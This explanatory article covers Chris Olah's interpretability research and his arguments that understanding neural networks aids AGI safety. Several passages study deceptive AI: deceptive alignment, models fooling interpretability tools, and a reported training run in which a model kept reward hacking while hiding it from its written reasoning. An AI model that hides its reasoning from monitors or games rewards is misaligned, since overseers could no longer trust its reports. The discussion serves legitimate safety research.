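# Chris Olah's views on AGI safety and his case for interpretability research

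## Who is Chris Olah, and what did he set out to show about neural networks?

Chris Olah is a Canadian machine learning researcher who co-founded the AI company Anthropic and leads its interpretability research, the effort to work out what happens inside neural networks. He has long argued that people can understand these networks in detail, and he thinks that doing so would help them build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Many people in AI safety first encountered this argument in 2019, in a post by the researcher Evan Hubinger called "Chris Olah's views on AGI safety". The argument depends on networks being understandable inside, and Olah spent much of his early career gathering evidence that they are.

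### What a neural network is

A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and outputs a number. In many networks, a step called the ReLU first replaces any negative total with zero, so a neuron either outputs zero or "fires" to some degree. The numbers a network computes while processing an input, such as a picture or sentence, are its activations. They change with each input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

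Engineers choose a neural network's layout and a measure of error, but they don't set its weights by hand. The weights start out random, and an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts them all slightly to reduce the error. The trained network may classify photographs very well, and its makers can look up every number in it, but none of the numbers is labeled. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) contrasted this with ordinary software. A programmer starts from a goal, writes source code, and compiles it into a binary, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Training goes straight from the goal to something like the binary, with no source code to consult.

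Olah and his collaborators use the term "mechanistic interpretability" for the attempt to recover something like source code from a neural network. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), he distinguished it from work on saliency maps, which mark the parts of a photograph that most affected the answer "dog". In his view, even a good saliency map does not show what algorithm produced the answer. He compared the weights to a compiled program's instructions and the activations to the memory those instructions operate on. An instruction means little to someone who does not know what the memory holds, so researchers have to work out both together.

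### From explaining to reverse engineering

Olah entered the field without a degree, through the Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people to pursue their own projects. He became known for explaining other people's ideas on a blog. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* (2021), he attributed this to his unusual combination of illustration skills and machine learning knowledge. He said he was plausibly the best in the world at the two combined for a while, though he wasn't exceptional at either alone.

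Olah joined Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, as an intern and became a research scientist there (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Who is Chris Olah?*, 2026). In 2015 he was second author of the post that launched DeepDream, a program that alters a photograph to strengthen whatever a part of a network responds to, with hallucinatory results. *Feature Visualization* (2017) turned the same idea into a research method, which starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step until a chosen neuron fires as strongly as possible. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) combined such images with other tools to show how a network builds a complex concept from simple parts. Olah also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which set out practical research problems about accidents in machine learning systems.

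From 2018 to 2020, Olah led OpenAI's interpretability group, known as the Clarity team. He then left with several colleagues, including Dario Amodei, over concerns about AI safety, and they founded Anthropic in 2021.

### Distill

Olah also helped start a journal in those years. He thought that science suffered from what he called research debt, by analogy with the messy code that programmers leave behind when they hurry. New results build on poor explanations, half-digested ideas and bad notation, so the field gets harder for each newcomer to learn. Few people had a reason to fix this, because machine learning gave much of its credit to papers that beat earlier scores on standard benchmarks. A young researcher who spent months on an explanation or an interactive diagram might have no publication to show for it.

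Olah helped to found Distill to change that. The journal ran from 2016 to 2021, by its own dates. It published articles as web pages with interactive diagrams and offered $10,000 prizes for outstanding explanation. Reviewers and authors used the same worksheet. According to Distill's guide for authors, the editors had to reject many articles good enough to appear elsewhere. Volunteer editors spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, helping with diagrams, prose and structure.

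In July 2021 Distill announced a hiatus, which later became indefinite, in a notice drafted by Olah and three colleagues (Distill, 2021). The founders had believed that a journal would help people who wrote explanations and made visualisations get ordinary academic credit. They no longer believed this, because open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and conservative ones gave Distill no more weight than a blog. The shortage of people with both the scientific and design skills for such articles, and the enormous effort each article took, were bigger obstacles than the lack of a venue. Editors also had to champion authors and then accept or reject their work, critics complained about how many articles were by editors, and several volunteers burned out.

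The editors still thought that Distill had done a lot of good, through its mentoring and through articles such as Gabriel Goh's interactive account of momentum, a standard technique for speeding up training. But they did not think that being a journal had much to do with it. Distill published the articles on which Olah's case rests, but by its editors' account it failed as a way to influence academic careers.

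### The three claims of "Zoom In"

The first of those articles, *Zoom In*, appeared in March 2020 and opened a series called Circuits. In it, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying a network neuron by neuron, and even weight by weight, the way early microscopists studied tissue. They wanted claims small enough to be falsifiable. Anyone who understands a circuit, for example, should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. Hubinger welcomed the article in a 2020 post as a step towards machine learning that resembles the natural sciences and seeks understanding first, as he had earlier said Olah believed it should.

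Olah and colleagues made three claims, all of which they called speculative. They noted that Theodor Schwann's 1839 cell theory also made three claims, and that the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong. Most of their evidence came from one network, InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons, trained on the labelled photographs in ImageNet.

Olah and his colleagues claimed first that the basic units of a network are features, which are properties of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear, that the network represents internally. A feature may correspond to one neuron or to a weighted combination of neurons in a layer, which they called a direction. Their evidence came from thousands of hours of looking at neurons. In a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah said that about 3,000 neurons were understood "quite well", with roughly 80 per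 cent coverage in the early layers. Some of these neurons did things nobody had predicted. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, a later article in the series, describes fifteen neurons in one layer that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Unexpected findings like this are some evidence that researchers are not just reading their own expectations into the network.

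There was plenty of room for doubt, though. Other researchers held that networks rely mainly on texture, so a neuron that seemed to detect dog heads might really respond to a kind of fur. Some neurons were polysemantic, responding to unrelated things such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The central term, "feature", was also loose, and three years later Olah conceded that he had no compelling definition of it. He did not want a definition that relied on human understanding. He believed a feature was a fundamental unit of the network's computation, but he could not make that precise.

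The second claim was that weights connect features into circuits, which people can read as algorithms. The team supported this with a handful of worked cases. In one, InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right. Each pathway inhibits the other over several layers, and a later neuron responds to either orientation. The researchers also tested such readings by intervention. When they removed a neuron that detects a right-facing head and neck, the network began to misclassify animals facing right, as their reading of the circuit predicts.

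The claim of universality, that similar features and circuits form in different networks, had the least support, and Olah and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal. They had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four vision networks of different designs, and some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places. They did not know whether these simple features were typical. This mattered because if features and circuits differed from network to network, researchers would have to start over with each new model. In the 2024 interview, Olah added that later work had found high-low frequency detectors in rodents, but he still called the broader idea, that artificial and biological networks converge on the same features, wild speculation.

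### How InceptionV1 detects a car

Neuron 4c:447, in the middle-to-late part of InceptionV1, fires when there is a car in its part of the image. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means it applies the same small grid of weights at every place in the image. An earlier neuron is connected to a later one by a grid of weights, 5 by 5 for example, with one weight for each relative position. When the earlier neuron fires at a given position, it excites the later one if the weight for that position is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

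Some of the car neuron's strongest connections to the previous layer are to detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. The positions of the weights show how these parts are arranged. Windows excite the car neuron towards the top of the grid, wheels towards the bottom, and car bodies almost everywhere, especially in the lower part.

In an example with invented numbers, a window adds 2 to the score in the upper half and subtracts 1 in the lower half, a wheel does the reverse, and bodywork adds 1 anywhere. An upright car scores 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. An overturned car has the same parts in the wrong places, so it scores −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, which the ReLU turns into zero. A house front with a window at the top scores 2, a weak response. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Olah called the real version a "very simple, crude recipe". No programmer wrote it, and he found it by reading the network's weights.

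This reading is slightly simplified, because the published grids merge two successive steps of the network and leave out a ReLU between them. It also covers only one layer. Olah and colleagues reported that the next layer spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs, an arrangement they called superposition. A more basic problem is that the explanation fails if a label is wrong, for example if the "window detector" really responds to something else. In his 2023 talk, Olah answered that the picture attached to a neuron works like a variable name in a program, and that the real content lies in the weights. Anyone who doubts the window detector can examine the weights that connect it to earlier neurons, then do the same for those neurons, and so on back to the pixels.

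### Testing the curve detectors

That is a lot of work, but the Clarity team did it thoroughly for one family of neurons. Layer 3b of InceptionV1 has ten neurons that seem to detect curves, each in a different orientation. Curves are easy to draw, and the layer is close enough to the pixels for researchers to trace every connection back to the input.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) began with feature visualisation. Whenever they optimised an image to make one of these neurons fire, they got curves, even when they also optimised for variety among the images. Everything in such an image is there because it made the neuron fire more, so the test separates what causes the neuron to fire from what merely correlates with its firing. But it covers only the neuron's strongest responses.

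For the rest of the range, the team used photographs and studied a single neuron, 3b:379, which fires in 11 per cent of cases. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired. His labels matched the firing well when it was strong, but most of the firing is weak, and many of the images that caused weak firing seemed to contain no curve. When the team weighted each level of firing by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise, and showed that some of the "unrelated" images contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed. That explanation may well be right, but they found those curves by visualising what had excited the neuron, and a sceptic could object that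 this uses the neuron's own response to judge whether it fired correctly.

The photographs had another weakness, which was that many of those that activated 3b:379 most strongly were of clocks. So the team drew its own stimuli. Plain drawn curves pushed neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation. Colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp angles produced a weaker response, which grew as the researchers rounded the corner. When they rotated photographs of curves, one neuron gradually stopped firing as the neuron for the next orientation started. The drawings also exposed a fault, since barely visible changes in a curve could change the response by several standard deviations.

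The remaining tests used the weights. Each curve detector takes input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. Those with a similar orientation excite it at every point along the arc, and those with the opposite orientation inhibit it. Later neurons use the curve detectors' output to recognize circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, as one would expect if the detectors really do detect curves.

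The team then tried to rebuild the circuit by hand. Olah wrote a small program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, using only the team's understanding of the algorithm. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) found that on drawn curves the handmade neurons approximated the network's own across a range of sizes and orientations, though they handled colour and texture less well. This test is the hardest to explain away, because a mistaken account of the mechanism would be unlikely to produce a working copy. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), Olah said the largest circuit that researchers had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters.

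Olah and colleagues acknowledged that even together, the tests could not rule out a rare second trigger for these neurons. The work was also slower than the team had expected, with the curve family taking months instead of a week. Cammarata and colleagues replied that the main function of a neuron family is usually obvious at a glance, and that they had spent the months on detail and on methods that others could reuse. In his 2020 talk, Olah challenged the field to understand one whole network completely, which he said no one had yet done for any non-trivial network.

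## How did Olah think that understanding networks would make AGI safer?

Olah had written little about his views on AGI when Evan Hubinger published an account of them in November 2019, four months before "Zoom In". *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) drew on long exchanges with Olah, but Hubinger warned that it was his own interpretation and not necessarily what Olah believed. Olah commented on the post that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views".

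Olah's one correction was that whatever seemed new to people in AI safety came more from a community loosely clustered around Distill than from him. For example, Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea of microscope AI, and Nick Cammarata had coined the term. Olah added that some people in that community disagreed with him, especially about safety and strategy. He endorsed the post as a whole, though the wording and some of the inferences are Hubinger's. The post lists four ways interpretability could help, in Olah's order of importance.

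### Auditing a model before release

In Hubinger's account, interpretability gives developers a "mulligan", the golfer's word for a free second shot. Before they release a model, they use all their tools to check what it has learned. If it has learned a proxy for the intended goal, one that matched the goal in training but could diverge from it later, they discard the model and train another. Ideally, they would audit continually as they built more capable systems, to find problems early.

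This only works if the tools find flaws reliably. The Clarity team measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher alters a network, for instance so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher then has to work out exactly what changed, using only interpretability tools and without looking at the network's errors. This ban makes the game realistic, since a dangerous flaw might cause no visible errors before release.

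Hubinger added the condition that the model must not be actively trying to deceive the tools. That excludes deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while holding other goals. The network that mislabels dogs and cats isn't trying to deceive the auditor, so winning the game doesn't show that the same tools would expose a model that is. Repeated second shots also carry a risk. If developers keep retraining until a model passes, they may end up with a sound model or with one whose flaw their tools can't detect, and a pass becomes weaker evidence of soundness with each attempt.

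### Designing networks deliberately

Machine learning researchers mostly make progress by trying many techniques and keeping whatever scores well. Olah hoped that better tools would let them understand why a system worked while they were designing it, which would also give them a better idea of how it might fail.

He also expected researchers' attitudes to change. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood might not realise what to worry about in a bigger one. Once they have seen someone analyse a bridge's structure, they notice when nobody has done it. In the same way, researchers who came to expect at least a partial understanding of their models might become alarmed by the parts they did not understand.

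The difficulty is that trial and error works very well. In the comments, Olah gave an example from his own research. InceptionV1 has a cluster of neurons for three-dimensional curvature that all form in one specific place, so someone who wanted a network to understand curvature better might add neurons there. His team had taken a long time to reach that tentative conclusion. Meanwhile, he wrote, someone else had added a bunch of layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results.

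### Feedback on how a model reaches its answer

Olah thought developers could reward or penalise a network during training for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer itself, much as teachers ask students to show their work. He and his co-authors had argued for this in "The Building Blocks of Interpretability". Feedback on outputs alone cannot correct a fault that seldom shows up in them during training, but feedback on the decision process might. The Clarity team was also working on "model diffing", a systematic comparison of the concepts in different models, which an overseer could use to follow how a model changes as it trains.

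Olah and his co-authors warned in brackets that, without care, "this may lead to the model fooling us". This can happen because gradient descent makes whatever changes to the weights reduce the penalty. Some changes do this by removing the bad reasoning, and others by keeping it in a form that the tool does not detect.

Google later did something close to this by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for "reward hacks", ways to score well without doing the task as intended, also affected the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before it answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Open mentions of hacking fell by 61 per cent, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by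 26 per cent, and the share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. The run was small and not part of any production model.

Google penalized written words, while Olah had in mind feedback on a network's internal workings. Leaving out a sentence may be much easier for a model than rerouting a computation, but Google's figures don't show how much easier. Still, Google's results are a clear case of the failure he and his co-authors had warned about. They also suggest a conflict within his plan, because developers who train against a tool can't fully trust it in a later audit, and he ranked auditing as the greatest benefit.

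The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a more practical doubt in the comments on the 2019 post. Turning a network into readable code and then correcting it through feedback seemed to him a very inefficient way to write a program.

### Microscopes instead of agents

Olah liked to point out that people in AI safety worried about a race to build dangerous systems, yet seemed to have accepted that somebody had to build agents, which act in the world. He suggested an alternative called microscope AI, in which developers would train a model to predict data, study what it had learned, and leave any action to people or to a separate automated process. For example, a microscope version of Google Translate would give users the knowledge of language implicit in the model, rather than a translation.

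The researcher Steven Byrnes thought the main safety benefit of such a system was that it would not model the consequences of its own outputs, which would rule out manipulation and deceit. But he considered it an open question whether anyone could train a capable one safely.

Olah did not expect microscopes to compete with agents, so he put his hopes mostly in the other three routes. According to Hubinger, he had not entirely given up on the field turning away from agents. Even if it didn't, a coalition with very good tools and a strong lead over its rivals might be able to rely on microscopes for quite some time.

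Board games offer a test of the idea, because game-playing programs already contain knowledge that people lack. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post about a year later, observed that strong Go programs had changed how people play. But players had learned from the programs' moves and estimated chances of winning, and Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from looking inside the programs. Charbel-Raphaël made the same complaint in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), but later acknowledged an exception. Schut and colleagues had found new concepts inside the chess program AlphaZero in 2023 and taught them to skilled players. This was a success for the idea, although AlphaZero is an agent, and Charbel-Raphaël expected future general-purpose models to teach people such concepts directly.

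### Would powerful models stay readable?

Each of these plans requires people to understand very capable models. Hubinger wrote that Olah differed from many others in AI safety mainly in believing that very strong interpretability was possible. Olah pictured the result as human-readable code that was faithful to the network, though it might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system.

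Olah drew a graph of how interpretable models are as they become more capable. The curve starts high, because simple models such as linear regressions are easy to read from their coefficients, and then falls. Olah's theory was that middling networks lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations. Networks with more capacity can form the proper concepts, and he had found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier. He therefore expected the curve to rise until models reached about human level, then fall again as their concepts stayed crisp but became increasingly alien.

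If the graph is right, interpretability should be useful up to and including AGI, though perhaps not far past it. That would help most if AI improves gradually, because developers would then have time to work with models near the top of the curve. Hubinger thought the final drop came from assuming that people would interpret models unaided, and that with AI assistance they might still understand them.

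A comparison of two image classifiers is weak evidence for a forecast about AGI, and large language models have since provided a better test. Filan raised the separate problem that a network may use clear concepts that outsiders still cannot recover from its parts. People's concepts are clear to them, but neuroscientists struggle to identify those concepts from the wiring of a brain. When another commenter asked where the Go program AlphaGo Zero would sit on the graph, Olah guessed that it had abstractions no human player had, and hoped that people could learn them with effort. He thought the curve would fall because each new abstraction would take more work to understand.

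Wei Dai also asked what "faithful" meant. Gabriel Goh, who worked on Olah's team but did not claim to speak for him, proposed that the readable version should be able to replace the original network with no effect on its final accuracy. The field was nowhere near this standard in 2023, when Ryan Greenblatt commented on Charbel-Raphaël's post. Greenblatt estimated that the curve-detector work, among the most thorough there was, explained about 50 per cent of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Because the last improvements take by far the most training, he thought the work probably explained well under 10 per cent of what training had built into the network.

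People often told Olah that his progress on vision would not carry over to models that were very large, used language or made plans. In 2019, he said this was reasonable and agreed that his approach might stop working at some point. But he replied that many people in 2013 had considered it impossible to really understand vision models, so his critics risked moving the goalposts. He also admitted he was "probably more motivated by aesthetics than optimism".

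### Changing the field without speeding it up

Deliberate design would require much of the machine learning field to shift to cataloguing and explaining what models do. Olah thought researchers might switch because interpretability didn't need the computing power that only a few laboratories had, still offered plenty of easy discoveries, and fitted traditional scientific ideals. Distill was meant to give them academic credit for this work.

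He also wanted to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to trace circuits and pathways and what evidence claims about them require. Experiments would be far easier to run on a neural network than on an animal brain, and Olah thought these researchers could get funding. By 2023, however, Charbel-Raphaël was complaining that too many junior AI safety researchers were choosing interpretability. Richard Ngo, who defended the field in a comment, agreed that people were probably overweighting it.

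Better understanding could also help companies build powerful AI sooner. Hubinger wrote that interpretability probably does speed up capabilities, and that Olah accepted this as a real drawback. Olah's answer depended on whether deliberate design could outperform automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many network layouts. If it could, AI would advance faster, but researchers would also understand what they were building. If it couldn't, interpretability would not speed up progress but would still be useful for audits.

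A commenter, Raemon, objected that researchers might come to understand enough to build general intelligence but not enough to make it safe. Hubinger replied that evolution had produced general intelligence without any understanding, so opaque methods could probably produce it too. In that case, it would be better if the fastest route to AGI were also a more transparent one.

Olah replied that he expected interpretability to help safety well before it sped up capabilities, because trial and error was so far ahead as a way to improve models. He said he would be more cautious if that changed. Byrnes suggested separating understanding what a particular trained model is doing, which helps safety, from understanding why one design works better than another, which mostly helps capabilities. Olah doubted that the two would stay separate. He had asked leading researchers what would make them care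 about interpretability, and nearly all wanted it to show them how to improve their models. He concluded that the field would grow much faster once it could do that, and that it would start to help capabilities at the same point.

This answer is candid, but it means that the success Olah hoped for would also bring the danger. Charbel-Raphaël had warned about this danger in 2023, but in a later review judged the warning probably wrong, because interpretability had not significantly boosted capabilities by then.

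### The case against auditing for deception

Charbel-Raphaël mainly criticised the hope of catching deceptive models by looking inside them. He argued that a feature is not dangerous in itself. A model with a feature for guns may only be able to recognise guns, and a model can know about lies without telling them. Other methods also looked easier to him. If a laboratory announced that it had found deception in a model, he thought it would most likely have found it through ordinary prompting.

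Charbel-Raphaël also borrowed an argument from Hubinger himself that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when an auditor inspects it, just as a factory-cleaning robot has no plans for what it would do in a jungle. The model might behave well because that is generally a good way to gain influence, and form a plan only when an opportunity appears.

Ngo objected to judging basic science by its foreseeable uses, since nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before anyone understood it. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind thought interpretability could give other safety methods new abilities. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, each might criticise the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments. These are good reasons to fund the research, but they don't resolve the point about the robot. If a model has no plan yet, auditors have to find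 its disposition to make one, and neither Ngo nor Shah explained how.

Dmitry Vaintrob addressed hidden deception more directly in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*. He granted that a network could in principle hide deception as securely as a cipher hides a message. But training produces a special class of networks, and he saw no reason to expect them to be as hard to read as possible. Deception is also a high-level behaviour, so auditors might be able to detect it without understanding every neuron. He took most seriously the objection that AGI might well arrive before the tools were ready. In a later review, Charbel-Raphaël conceded that "out of reach" was a little too strong, but maintained that auditing for deception was much simpler without interpretability.

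### How hard might the problem be?

In June 2023 Olah set out his view of the wider problem in a Twitter thread. He did not know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, so he treated the difficulty as a probability distribution. It ranged from trivial problems, through ones as hard as building a steam engine or the Apollo programme, to ones as hard as P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. He described safety research as "eating marginal probability", because each advance covered somewhat harder cases than the last. In the hardest cases he did not think anyone could solve the problem soon, and researchers would need to produce strong evidence of that. He listed mechanistic interpretability as one way to produce it, so the method could be useful even where a second shot would not help.

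Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, used the same graph in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025). He wrote that the problem would be at the easy end if developers only had to train away bad behaviour that they could readily detect. He thought Apollo-level difficulty was still very possible and doubted that the problem was as hard as P versus NP, though he said it could come close. He argued that more capable models will get better at pretending to be aligned in tests, but that it is not clear they will get better at doing so without thinking about the pretence. If so, researchers could still catch them by examining their internals. This would work on a model that recognises a test and pretends to be aligned, but not on one like the robot, which behaves well out of general habit and has no plan for researchers to find.

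## Can large models be taken apart into pieces that people understand?

All of Olah's plans depend on someone labelling a network's parts correctly, which is difficult when neurons are polysemantic, like the one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. If that neuron excites a later one, the single weight between them isn't enough to tell whether the later neuron is using the cat, the car or both. An auditor who finds one harmless thing that a neuron responds to also can't rule out that it responds to something rarer.

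Language models looked even harder to interpret. Most are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons, which processes each token separately. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described a neuron in a small transformer that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

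### Storing three features in two neurons

Olah and his colleagues thought superposition caused this. On this hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), on which Olah was the last author, worked out the idea in very small networks.

Suppose a network has two neurons and three features to represent. The two neurons' activations describe a point on a plane, so the network can give each feature an arrow of length 1 from the centre, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. To read how strongly a feature is present, a later layer takes the dot product of the point and that feature's arrow, which measures how far the point lies in the arrow's direction. The dot product of any two different arrows is −0.5.

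If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so the result is correct. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, each has a reading of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half its true strength. If all three are active at strength 1, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero.

This only works when features are rarely active together. If three features are each active 1 per cent of the time, independently of one another, then two or more are active together in about 1 per cent of the cases where any is active. If each is active half the time, the figure is 57 per cent.

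Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were often active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were rarely active, it kept more of them, with some interference between them. Larger networks can fit in far more features this way, since a space with thousands of dimensions holds a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles.

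These experiments show that training can produce superposition, but not that it does so in large models. To argue that it does, Elhage and colleagues relied mainly on how well their predictions fitted what researchers had seen of polysemantic neurons. This evidence is indirect, because polysemantic neurons can have other causes. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* stresses the distinction between superposition and polysemanticity. If a network had exactly as many features as neurons but stored them in directions that don't line up with single neurons, each neuron would still respond to several things.

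### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is real, researchers need to recover the features from the tangle. Anthropic's main tool for this was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's activations as a few active features from a long learned list. It takes a list of activations x and computes

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x′ = W_d f + b_d

Here f holds the strength of each feature, and x′ is the attempt to rebuild x from those strengths. W_e and W_d are grids of weights, and b_e and b_d are lists of constants. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction. Training minimises

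loss = (squared distance between x and x′) + λ × (sum of f)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty. Researchers also fix the length of each direction in W_d, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking f and enlarging W_d.

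In the three-arrow example, an autoencoder that has learned the right directions can rebuild a point with one active feature perfectly by giving that feature a value of 1. With λ = 0.1, the loss is then 0 + 0.1 = 0.1. Giving the feature a value of 0.95 instead lowers the loss slightly, to 0.05² + 0.095 = 0.0975. The penalty that makes the features sparse therefore also makes the autoencoder underestimate their values.

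In Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They broke the neurons' activity down into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and Hebrew text. One team member rated how interpretable features and neurons were, on a scale up to 14, without knowing which was which. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. When the researchers replaced the neurons' activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, the model kept 79 per cent of the benefit that the neurons had given its predictions.

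In May 2024 the team published results from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle of the model's residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. One feature fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they held this feature at ten times its usual maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. This is better evidence than a list of matching passages because it shows that the feature affects what the model does.

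### What the features leave out

The list of features for Claude 3 Sonnet was far from complete. The model could name every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60 per cent of them, even in the largest autoencoder. About 65 per cent of that autoencoder's features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated how much the missing activity mattered. Replacing the residual stream at one layer with a leading autoencoder's reconstruction usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying circuits would require such replacements at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse. Bushnaq thought many people had missed this because papers reported losses on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one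 from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing the loss takes more computing power when it is already low. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, broadly agreed but thought the conversion into computing power was hard to get right. He guessed that the autoencoders could still be useful.

The features also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the model. In a small autoencoder, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger one, that feature had split into three, and neither autoencoder is obviously the correct one. David Chanin and colleagues reported in 2024 that a feature that seemed to mean "begins with S" could fail to activate on a word such as "short" because a more specific feature activated instead. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from the same model,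 changing only the random starting weights, and found that only 30 per cent of the features matched. These results are a serious problem for the idea that features are a network's fundamental units.

A tidy explanation may not reflect anything the network learned. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. They pointed out that sparse autoencoders and other methods can give plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives, as statisticians would.

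Another doubt is whether features are directions at all. In a July 2024 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's team publishes its research, Olah explained that under this assumption a network represents two features together by adding their directions, and a stronger feature by a longer arrow in the same direction. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He also found pairs of directions that each produced one task but, when added together, produced an unrelated one. His results show that an arrow's meaning can change with its length, which a list of directions would not reveal. Because he searched for directions with these properties, it is unclear from his results how often a model's own features behave this way.

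### Tracing a rhyme

A list of features does not explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. In two studies published in March 2025, Anthropic tried to trace the steps in between for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model of the time. It used attribution graphs, which are diagrams showing the estimated influence of features on one another and on the output for a single prompt.

To make an attribution graph, the researchers trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder to imitate the model's blocks of neurons, using about 30 million features. They ran a prompt and recorded which features were active, adding "error" terms for whatever the imitation got wrong. They held the attention steps fixed as they were on that prompt. Each feature's direct effect on a later one was its strength times the weight between them, so a feature at strength 3 with a weight of 0.5 contributed 1.5.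 Finally, they removed the minor connections and grouped similar features by hand.

One prompt asked Claude for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude finished with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, and that these features influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. The researchers had expected Claude, which produces one token at a time, to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

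The researchers then tested this on Claude itself instead of the imitation. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they also added a feature for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme. Across 25 poems, Claude ended the line with the added word in 70 per cent of cases. This is strong evidence of planning, even if the features aren't the network's fundamental units. If the arrow for "rabbit" were an arbitrary mixture, changing it would be unlikely to produce a sensible line with the chosen ending.

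The method often fails, though. The researchers said it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published were successes. When they ran the imitation without the error terms, its most likely next token matched the model's only about half the time. Because the researchers held attention fixed, the graphs could not show why the model attended to one word and not another, which is sometimes the most important step. Even for prompts of a few dozen words, a graph took hours to interpret and covered only part of the computation.

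### Cammarata's case against the original evidence

All of this work assumed that individual neurons were too tangled to study directly. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote "Zoom In", had helped convince the field of that. In a project he started at OpenAI, only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure used. In October 2026, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, he argued in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and Olah had misread the evidence.

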